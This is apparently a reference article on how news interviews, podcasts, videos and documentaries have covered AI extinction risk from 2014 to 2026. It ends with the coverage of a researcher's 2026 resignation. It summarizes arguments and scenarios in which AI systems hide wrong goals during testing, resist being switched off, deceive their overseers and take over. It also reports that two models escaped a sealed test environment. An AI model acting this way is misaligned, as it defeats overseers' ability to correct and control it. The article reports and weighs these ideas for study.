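# Media coverage of AI existential risk and the influence of prominent interviews on audiences

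## How AI extinction became a subject for general audiences

Some AI researchers, including several heads of the companies that build the most capable systems, think artificial intelligence could kill every human being or cause a severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This is usually called existential risk. For years the idea circulated mostly among philosophers, a few researchers and readers of science fiction. Since 2023 it has become a regular subject of news interviews, podcasts, online videos and public debates, which is where most people outside the field have come across it. Supporters of the coverage think the public deserves to be warned about a threat to people's lives, while critics think it presents speculation as news and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.

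### The argument, and some vocabulary

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Several companies are openly trying to build it. A system good enough at AI research could help design its successor, which would be even better at that research, so the final advance to superintelligence might be quick. Developers train such a system on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals line by line, and it can behave well in tests while pursuing something they never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it were also far more capable than those people, they would lose and have no second chance. Humans could die as a side effect, without any hatred on the system's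 part, as animals do when a city spreads over their habitat.

Critics dispute every step of this argument. Some doubt that superintelligence is possible or close, while others doubt that the improvement would be fast or that trained systems have stable goals at all. Separately, people could cause a catastrophe by using AI to kill, for example by designing a pathogen, even if the AI had no wayward goal. Interviews often fail to distinguish between these two risks.

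P(doom) is a half-joking name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Such estimates often lose details when they are repeated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives the same range as Hinton's odds of "AI-driven catastrophe", with no time limit, and links it to Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023. Two people who quote the same p(doom) may have different events in mind, because a catastrophe may leave survivors and the estimates may cover different periods.

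In media studies, framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out, which can change how audiences judge it. A report on a new model that writes software can open with programmers' jobs or with the chance that the model will speed up work on its own successor, and both versions could contain the same facts. Agenda setting is the influence of coverage on which issues audiences consider important. If the evening news covered AI every night for a month, more viewers might name it in a poll about the country's biggest problems, even if none of them had changed their mind about how dangerous it is.

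### The warnings of 2014

A philosophy book brought the first burst of mass-media attention. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a dense work that sets out a version of the argument above, in the summer of 2014. By August it ranked among the top 25 nonfiction e-books on the New York Times list, according to *Superintelligence on NYT bestseller list* (2014), a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. That was a respectable rank for an academic book, but its readership was still small, and Bostrom's more famous readers reached a larger audience. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes Elon Musk promoting the book on Twitter with the remark that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommending it too.

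Musk went further on 24 October 2014, at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When an audience member asked him about AI, he said that people should be very careful with it and that, if he had to pick the greatest threat to human existence, "it's probably that" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). The headlines left out his qualifiers, "if I were to guess" and "probably". The headline that stuck came from another remark at the same event, and *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) brought it from TIME to Fortune's readers.

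Stephen Hawking's warning came on 2 December 2014, also more or less by accident. The BBC had asked the physicist about new software for the computer he spoke through, and his reply became the basis for its article *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he said. Such an AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The article also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". Coverage in 2014 was thus already pairing a famous person's alarm with a calmer voice from the industry.

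The AI in that BBC story was a program, adapted from a smartphone keyboard, that guessed the next word Hawking might want. Readers had little else to connect the warning to. Over the following months, opinion writers tried to debunk Musk and Gates in a series of articles by pointing out how limited existing AI was. They missed Bostrom's argument that making a superintelligence safe might take so long that the work should begin decades in advance.

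### ChatGPT and the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting readers try an AI chatbot for themselves. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They report a tenfold rise in coverage in their abstract, but their monthly averages, 132 articles before the launch and 842 after, show a rise of a little more than sixfold.

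The tone also changed. The researchers used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, then picked out the labels to do with danger, such as warnings, weapons and theft. At least one of these labels appeared in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after it. Two annotators then read 400 of the danger sentences. In the earlier half, AI was the source of the danger in roughly a third (35% by one annotator's count, 31% by the other's). In the rest, it was neutral or was helping against some other danger. In the later half, AI was the source of the danger in about two thirds.

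Very little of this shift was about extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues trace it mainly to particular abuses such as fraud, and then to vaguely described threats, whose share of the danger sentences about doubled. The closest marker of the extinction debate in their data is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that performs a wide range of tasks as well as people do. AGI appeared in about 1.9% of articles in both halves, but the count rose from 15 articles to 100 because overall coverage grew. People who read the news in general therefore came across AGI far more often, even though a given AI article was no likelier to mention it.

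The sample also ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes coverage of that spring's warnings but almost none of the later coverage, and it excludes paywalled papers such as the New York Times. The JRC (2025), the European Commission's research service, studied a longer period, counting 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) between January 2022 and July 2025. Coverage peaked in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. The JRC attributes these surges to advances in the technology, although May 2023 was also a month of famous warnings.

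Eliezer Yudkowsky was the first to take this opportunity. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian nonprofit, and had argued for about twenty years that AI would probably kill everyone, mostly on websites whose readers already cared about the subject. On 20 February 2023 he appeared on a podcast about cryptocurrency. Its hosts had wanted an episode on AI and ended up, as they described it, "deep down the rabbit hole". The episode, Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), lasts 98 minutes. An undated copy of its YouTube page from Bankless (2023) shows 294,537 views, not counting people who listened in a podcast app.

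A month later the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signers, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) demanded an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, without exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. His argument was old, but it was new for a mass-market news magazine to print it without toning it down.

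The article came up in the White House press room within a day. On 30 March a reporter told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that according to one expert "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development paused indefinitely, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, identifies the reporter as Peter Doocy of Fox News. The official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), notes laughter, and Jean-Pierre laughed too. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" She replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place". On the same day, one of the best-known interview podcasts about technology ran an interview with the same expert lasting three hours and 22 minutes (Fridman, 2023, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

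Hinton was much harder to dismiss. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and had spent a decade at Google. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which he said he had left the company to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had signed neither of that spring's open letters on AI. He said that until recently he had believed general AI was decades away, but that he no longer did. This change of mind was the most important news in the interview, because Hinton had helped invent the methods in question and had no record of alarm. Not all later reports led with it. Fortune (2023) opened with Hinton's regret over his life's work and with misuse by other people, quoting him that it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors". Readers of that opening could easily have missed that the "Godfather of A.I." was also worried about the machines themselves.

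The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, removed that ambiguity on 30 May. It published a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the end of the first day, including Hinton and the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement made no specific demands, which is surely part of the reason they could sign it, whereas the March letter had called for such people to stop. It put the word "extinction" on front pages with the backing of industry leaders, and journalists could no longer treat the idea as the view of one eccentric nonprofit.

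Hinton took the warning to television in October, on *60 Minutes*, the long-running Sunday news programme of the American network CBS. Scott Pelley first asked whether humanity knew what it was doing, and Hinton answered "No." He discussed the good that AI might do as well as the harm. According to CBS News' summary, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, he wanted experiments to understand the systems and laws to make their use ethical, and thought people might one day look back on the period as "a kind of turning point". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about what AI can do, went through the transcript line by line in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* and objected to a good deal of it. He concluded that Hinton had some of the science wrong but was right about the stakes.

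### From 2024 to August 2026

For a while the news came from people leaving AI companies. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg reports that his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about 1 million views in 48 hours. The social network X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so these figures are a better measure of how far a post spread than of how many people read it.

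*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, instead told a story month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, a fictional company automates its AI research in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and the AI eventually wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the other, they slow down in time, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered it as one plausible course of events, and his best guess for the key date was already a little later than 2027 when it came out. But its dates and plot, which the argument for extinction risk had lacked, were easy to talk about in an interview. Kokotajlo discussed it with Ross Douthat on a New York Times podcast in May, and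 Vice President JD Vance told Douthat the same month that he had read it.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. The title states the book's thesis, which applies to superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers, and the authors end by calling for an international ban. The publicity tour showed how far the subject had moved since the cryptocurrency podcast. The New York Times ran a profile of Yudkowsky, and he appeared on two of the paper's podcasts, *Hard Fork* and *The Ezra Klein Show*. Both authors went on Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. The book made the Times bestseller list, as Bostrom's had eleven years earlier, though Bostrom had not written his for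 general readers.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the signers included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, and the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment. The letter made a specific request, unlike the 2023 statement, which had named a danger without proposing a remedy. Its signers were also still employed at AI companies, whereas Hinton, Leike and Sharma had given their warnings as they left. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, described in NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), soon drew far more attention than the letter had.

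## How interviews, podcasts and video series present the risk

Coxon went on television to explain the resignation, but television guests have little time to explain anything. At an ordinary speaking pace, a five-minute interview is about 750 words, including the questions. That is enough to say that AI might kill everyone and that other serious people think so too, but it leaves hardly any room to explain why a system that seems helpful would turn on its makers. Viewers end up judging the guest's credentials instead of the argument, as with Hinton's flat "No" on *60 Minutes*, which carried weight because of who he was.

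P(doom) figures suit short interviews. "Twenty per cent" takes a second to say and sounds like a measurement, even when it is one person's guess. Asking what outcome the figure refers to, by when, and how the guest arrived at it would take up the rest of the slot.

A podcast of one to three hours gives the guest time to go through every step of the argument, and the host's attitude matters a great deal. The Bankless hosts mostly followed Yudkowsky's lead. Dwarkesh Patel challenged him later in 2023. According to Patel's notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why AI Will Kill Us, Aligning LLMs, Nature of Intelligence*, he spent four hours trying to think of reasons why AI might not kill everyone, while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. Patel advised listeners in a hurry to skip to a 69-minute stretch near the end about the main reasons he still thought doom unlikely. Other hosts have made up their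 minds in advance, as the comedian Adam Conover showed by taking his guests' side in the title of *Debunking AI’s “Existential Risk” with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*.

### Two warners and their hosts

Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, was a friendly host with real doubts when he interviewed Kokotajlo. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, opened by asking when Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, would be "fully operational". He then let Kokotajlo recount the story of *AI 2027* and explain why nobody in it notices that the systems have the wrong goals. Kokotajlo compared the systems to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but whose pay may reward something else. He said that governments, afraid of falling behind China, would put the systems in charge of factories and weapons.

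Kokotajlo said early on that this was one scenario among many, and that his own guess had already moved to 2028. Douthat said, "That's an extra year of human civilization." He never asked Kokotajlo for a p(doom).

Kokotajlo and Douthat spend almost no time on the extinction itself. "And then they kill all the people, all the humans," Kokotajlo says, and Douthat compares this to exterminating the rabbits that make it harder to grow carrots in the back garden. Kokotajlo refers people to *AI 2027* for the details. Spending so little time on this is sensible, since the contested claims all come earlier, but listeners would not learn from the conversation how software could kill eight billion people.

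Douthat's best challenge was about what intelligence can achieve. An AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency is impressive, he said, but this doesn't give it control of a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed that one has to go case by case. He noted that the United States took a couple of years to turn car factories into bomber factories in the Second World War, so superintelligences might convert factories to making robots in perhaps six months. His example was about production, but Douthat had asked about persuasion and political power. Kokotajlo had given a better answer earlier, though he didn't present it as one. In his story, the AI doesn't need to manipulate voters because a president with excellent forecasts and China close behind chooses to give it what it asks for.

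They also argued about speed. Douthat, who writes about zoning rules, guessed that five to ten years would pass between designing a robot plumber and mass-producing it. Kokotajlo called this "a reasonable take" but expected it to go much faster. Later he argued, more importantly, that five years instead of one would not help much if the systems spent all five deceiving the people in charge, so an objection to the timetable doesn't rebut the claim about control. Douthat also suggested that robot plumbers might never be much better than human ones, and that customers might stubbornly prefer the human. Kokotajlo didn't answer that objection, saying only that this was hard to predict and that "we'll find out how fast things go when the time comes".

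Ezra Klein, another Times columnist, challenged a more central part of the argument when he interviewed Yudkowsky in October 2025. Yudkowsky mainly made the familiar claim that training can produce unintended goals. He relied heavily on an analogy with evolution, which in a sense trained humans to have offspring but produced a species that invented contraception. Klein objected that today's chatbots mostly do what people want, and that companies correct them when they don't and can keep doing so as the systems improve.

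Yudkowsky has answered this objection in his writing, where he argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would not let anyone correct it. But he mostly answered Klein with more analogies. Several listeners who already agreed with him complained that he had not dealt with the objection, and some of the most popular comments under the video called him hard to follow. Others on his side thought the interview was close to ideal for newcomers. One listener blamed the length, saying that in a three-hour conversation Yudkowsky can find out what the host is missing and fit his explanation to it, but that he didn't have that time with Klein. That's a fair point, though Klein's question was predictable, and a guest on a book tour could have had a two-minute reply ready.

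### A sceptic on the same podcast

Since 2025, the sceptic that general-interest podcasts have turned to most readily is probably Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to have large effects, but object to predictions of both utopia and disaster because these treat AI as "akin to a separate species". The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, highlighted that passage.

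He made this argument on *Hard Fork*, the New York Times technology podcast, in April 2025. He said the power of an AI system depends on the environment in which people deploy it as well as on the system. "And that environment is something that we control," he added, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). If he is right, the argument for extinction fails at the step from ability to power, because a system that needs people's permission to move money or run a factory can't defeat them, however clever it is.

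The strongest challenge to this is that people might give their permission. They do in *AI 2027*, where the government sets up special economic zones without red tape so that the superintelligences can build faster. Kokotajlo had been the guest on *Hard Fork* a week before Narayanan, so the same audience heard both sides. But neither man had to answer the other, and listeners had to work out for themselves that the two disagree mainly about how governments would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss competitive pressure in their essay, and argue that regulators can handle it one industry at a time. This is plausible for self-driving cars but harder to believe of two rival armies, which is the case Kokotajlo worries about.

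The two men had already appeared together in *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), an episode from the science magazine Undark. Its hosts wanted to find some common ground between them and bring out points that get lost in "debate-style media". This approach is rare. More often, a sceptic appears alone to counter other guests, and sceptics too can face little challenge. One host of Capitalisn't, an economics podcast, introduced Narayanan by complaining that many AI experts turn into advocates or even "AI prophets", and said she had "searched hard for an AI skeptic".

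### Titles, trailers and clips

Most people who start a long interview don't finish it. Michaël Trazzi, who runs a podcast on AI safety and cuts other people's interviews into TikTok clips, found that viewers watched an average of only 12% of his most popular podcast episodes. The figure comes from the comments under Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety”* (2025), an attempt to work out which videos on AI risk give donors the most for their money. At that rate, the average viewer of a 90-minute interview would leave after about eleven minutes, and many more people see the title without starting the video.

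Hinton's June 2025 appearance on *The Diary of a CEO*, Steven Bartlett's popular British podcast, shows how promotion can change a guest's message. The producers called the episode "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" In the episode notes (*Godfather of AI*, 2025), they advertise "a real 20% chance" of human extinction, with "human extinction" in capitals. They kept only the top of the range Hinton had given the BBC six months earlier and left out the thirty-year time frame.

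Hinton holds out some hope in his interview on The Diary Of A CEO, saying there is a chance that researchers will learn to build "AI that won't want to take over from us". A summary of the interview singles out that line and a much more famous one, that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". The chicken line works well in a clip because it needs no context, but it shows only that being the less intelligent party can go badly. The dispute is over whether machines will become that much more intelligent than people, and whether they would then treat people as people treat chickens.

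Bartlett asks Hinton to explain his views more than he challenges them, at least in the best-known passages. He begins the interview on The Diary Of A CEO by asking why people call Hinton the godfather of AI. In the trailer at the start of *Godfather of AI*, he asks what Hinton would tell people about their careers in a world of superintelligence. Hinton answers, "Train to be a plumber," and Bartlett says that he will. A month earlier, Kokotajlo had told Douthat that robots would replace plumbers as well. Hinton and Kokotajlo could both be right if plumbing jobs outlast office jobs but eventually disappear too, though a ten-second exchange in a trailer is too short to explain this.

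Clips can be longer than that. Trazzi found that six of his ten most successful TikToks ran for more than a minute and four for more than two. The biggest, a clip of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had 1.4 million views. By TikTok's count, about 217,000 people watched all of it and 11,000 went on to follow Trazzi's account. Two minutes is long enough for one complete answer but usually too short to include the host's objection and the guest's reply as well. A guest who replied badly in the full interview can therefore look convincing in the clip, and one who replied well gets no credit for it.

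### Explainer channels

The writers of a scripted video decide which objections to raise and how to answer them, with no host to object. They can also spend weeks getting an explanation right, which nobody can do in conversation. Four YouTube channels have done the most to bring the extinction argument to viewers through scripted videos.

Robert Miles is the oldest of them and the closest to a teacher. He explains technical ideas to the camera, and his description of his channel, as quoted by Stormy AI, a directory of online influencers, is "Videos about Artificial Intelligence Safety Research, for everyone". Much of his audience first saw him on Computerphile, a channel about computer science. When Marcus Abramovitch asked roughly fifty people in San Francisco to name someone who makes videos on AI safety, everyone named Miles first. Three of the people he asked worked in the field because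 of Miles.

Rational Animations makes cartoons, some about technical research and some closer to fables. AI Species (also called Species) belongs to Drew Spartz, who narrates dramatic accounts of where AI might lead, including one of *AI 2027*. Spartz wrote in the discussion of Abramovitch and Chen's figures that what matters is what people do after watching. He doesn't make short clips because he thinks their makers have so little influence over viewers.

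AI in Context is the newest of the video series, and its first film has been the biggest success. The series belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to choose careers that do a lot of good, and its presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor. The film came out in July 2025 and retells *AI 2027* in the style of a thriller, using pieces on a board. Its makers had hoped for 50,000 views at most, and by the end of the year it had 8.9 million. They thought people kept watching because it was a story. Critics who take AI risk seriously objected to the story format because it can show how a catastrophe might happen without giving any reason to expect one. One of them doubted that viewers would finish the film knowing how far the dates in *AI 2027* depend on its authors' personal judgement. Kokotajlo gave Douthat that warning in the first few minutes of their interview.

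Most of these channels depend on donors. The table uses Abramovitch and Chen's cost estimates, which count the makers' own time as a cost even when it was unpaid. The table includes *The Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast for people who follow AI closely. The last column comes from a recalculation by Michael Dickens, a commenter on their article.

| Channel | Estimated cost | Where the money came from | Views per dollar |
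|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000 (first film) | 80,000 Hours | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000, half of it Spartz's time | Partly its own earnings | 35 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | $750,000 over two years | Sponsors and advertising, about $500,000 | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million over ten years | Grants of about $300,000; self-funded early on | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | Grants, mainly from Open Philanthropy | 5 |

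Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large foundation that considers AI a serious threat to humanity. The FTX Future Fund, which gave Rational Animations $400,000 and was backed by a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, held the same view. This funding doesn't make the videos inaccurate, but no donor supports these channels to investigate whether the risk is small, so the videos are best treated as well-made advocacy. Bartlett's podcast runs on advertising, so its incentive is instead to keep the audience alarmed enough to stay.

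### Documentaries

Documentary makers have even more control than scriptwriters because they edit other people's words. They interview guests for hours and keep a few sentences, usually without the questions. They also choose the order of speakers, so an expert can seem to refute an argument they never heard.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which reached American cinemas in March 2026, is the most prominent film of this kind. Its directors are Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, and Charlie Tyrell. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. He talks to people who expect catastrophe and people who expect abundance, then raises his worries with the heads of AI companies. His personal story gives a general audience a reason to care and someone to identify with. But it also shifts attention from what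 AI will do to how Roher should feel about it. "Apocaloptimist" describes an attitude, which a viewer can share by the end without having decided whether either group is right.

Audio series have more time, so they can tell the history of the argument. An episode of *Good Robot*, The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), covers how Yudkowsky's circle convinced Elon Musk and Sam Altman that superintelligence could be deadly. It uses the field's best-known thought experiment, in which someone tells a very capable AI to make paperclips and it turns everything in reach into paperclips, including people. The example is memorable and easy to laugh at, and it can leave people thinking that the danger comes from badly worded instructions, when the larger worry is about training. One interviewee in *The Last Invention*, another documentary podcast, avoids the colourful version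 and expects the end to be "quite unceremonious", even boring.

### Minutes per dollar

Donors who pay for such videos want to know which ones are worth it. Abramovitch recommends grants for Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and Austin Chen helps to run it. Some of Manifund's most popular projects had been videos on AI safety and it was thinking of backing more, as Chen says in introducing *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the version on Manifund's own site. In September 2025 the two proposed a unit, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

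views × length in minutes × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the cost of the video gives a score per dollar. The first three terms are ordinary viewing time, and the other three are judgements:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random human being counts as 1, and an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion. Most values should lie between 1 and 10.
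- Qf is fidelity, or how well the video gets an important message across. The standard is a minute of an average Robert Miles video, so if it takes four minutes of another video to do as much good, that video scores a quarter.
- Qm is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. For someone whose favourite message is "work on AI safety" and who likes "pause AI" half as much, a video calling for a pause scores 0.5. A video in favour of building AI as fast as possible scores −1.

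One commenter tried the method on *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute short film about superintelligence. It had 507,000 views, and the commenter assumed that the average viewer watched a third of it, which gives about 4.6 million viewer-minutes. The commenter didn't know the film's cost, so used the $20,000 prize it had won and arrived at 228 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting. If the average viewer had watched only 12%, as with Trazzi's podcasts, the result would be 82.

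In Abramovitch and Chen's ranking, AI Species and *The Cognitive Revolution* were near the top. Well-produced videos of five to thirty minutes did well, while short clips and most long podcasts did badly. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth because it had spent more than all the others combined. *Doom Debates*, on which Liron Shapira argues with guests about whether AI will kill everyone, came third from last.

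Abramovitch estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 after an adjustment for its mostly American audience. The comparison with paid viewers favors the channels because Abramovitch multiplied every channel's minutes by at least 2 for its audience but used a multiplier of 1 for the paid viewers. Chen admitted that using a random person as the baseline might inflate the totals, and was more confident in the channels' ranking than in the numbers.

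The order is also shaky because it depends on who sets the weights. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi, using the same three factors, got 2.7. *Writing Doom* would score 46 with the first weight and 616 with the second, enough to move it from a poor investment to one of the best on the list. Trazzi had also given his TikTok clips 0.9 for fidelity, but halved that when he noticed that Abramovitch had rated even good podcasts at 0.5. Creators will argue for higher scores, but the method provides no way to tell which of the two men is right, and Abramovitch encouraged readers to use their own weights.

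Even the parts that look like facts were in dispute. Trazzi's clips scored 18 in the published figures and 389 by his own count, partly because Abramovitch had underestimated their viewing time about tenfold and partly because the two disagreed over how many weeks of work to charge for. Miles replied that the estimate had left out some 97 million minutes on Computerphile and overstated his funding, so that his score should be 12 to 15 times as high. (Chen pointed out that the cost included the value of Miles's unpaid time.)

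Dickens objected to counting minutes because the hundredth minute someone watches surely matters less than the first, so the measure favours long videos. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips rose from near the bottom to first place with 217, six times as many as AI in Context in second. Abramovitch replied by asking whether anyone had ever done anything because of a one-minute video. He would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than a hundred million watch for two minutes. Neither had data on what viewers did afterwards, so both relied on intuition, and I have no better basis for judging between them.

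Mox, a workspace with close ties to Manifund, offers twenty people three months of paid work in San Francisco in *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*. It bases its pitch, headed "An opportunity for attention arbitrage", on a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar.

Watch time may be the wrong target for videos meant to get people to act. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) gives the example of a small channel, Siliconversations, whose video urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every forty views. Rational Animations made a film with the same campaign group, ControlAI, that got 1.4 million views but, from what both told Trazzi, far fewer emails. He thinks this is because the Siliconversations video was entirely about sending the email, while most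 videos explain AI risk and put a link in the description. He proposes multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks, instead of by the minutes they watch.

Trazzi's channels had done badly under the original measure, so he had a motive to look for another. He also saw that his own proposal does not count the value of a video that starts someone on a career change lasting several years. Different formats may help at different stages, with clips introducing the subject and long podcasts informing people who already work on it. He first came across *AI 2027* in an interview on Patel's podcast, then read the text, watched the films by Spartz and 80,000 Hours, and cut clips from several more of Kokotajlo's interviews. Even then, he wrote, he was still missing a lot of the research behind it.

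## The Coxon resignation of September 2026 and its coverage

AI in Context's film about *AI 2027* took nearly six months to reach 8.9 million views. Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic passed 100 million views within days, although a view on X means much less than a view on YouTube. People who want more coverage of extinction risk and people who want less both cite this case, so the order of events matters.

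### The posts and the replies

Coxon is a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics at Cambridge. He spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he announced anything. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, he published seven posts on X, in which he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

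In his most repeated line, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so. This was a claim about what AI developers think, which his colleagues could confirm or deny, but TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported it as his own forecast.

Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of different failings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that he did not call the safety work at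 either company fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure of competition, and wrote that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. He replied on X, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

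Coverage soon left out details of Hubinger's estimate. Coxon's decade ends around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described all three of its researchers as warning about "this decade", and the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) applied the same period to Hubinger's 10%. Nolan compared the figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction, or something about as bad, from losing control of AI. The survey question had no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming than the matching figures suggest.

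Hubinger also said he thought the danger from today's publicly available models was low. An article on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence Could Wipe* (2026), includes this remark. Nolan's report and TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* quote his reply but leave the remark out.

### What the interviewers asked

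Several interviewers asked who stood to gain. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Fortune (2026) wrote that this protected him from the charge of profiting from his warning, but criticized him for not telling the public what to do. The protection is incomplete because he still has equity in OpenAI.

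On CNN, Anderson Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for regulation were just "lip service". Coxon answered that they were "begging to be regulated" and made the same point that evening on Fox News, according to *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction* (Shea, 2026). Kelly, who conducted his first long interview, asked about possible political motives and a connection to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders.

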